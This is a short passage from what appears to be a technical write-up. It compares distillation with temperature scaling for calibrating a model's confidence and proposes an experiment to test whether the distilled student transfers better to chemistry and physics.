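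Distillation has two possible advantages over temperature scaling. It needs no held-out questions, which matters when labelled data is scarce. A student's lower confidence might also carry over to new subjects more reliably than a tuned temperature, which *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes as highly specific to one dataset. The chemistry results are consistent with this second advantage, but a very high temperature would also have brought the ordinary adapter from 1.91 to about 1.39, close to the student's 1.32. An experimenter could test whether the student transfers better by tuning the temperature on OpenBookQA, leaving it unchanged for chemistry and physics, and comparing the result with the student's.
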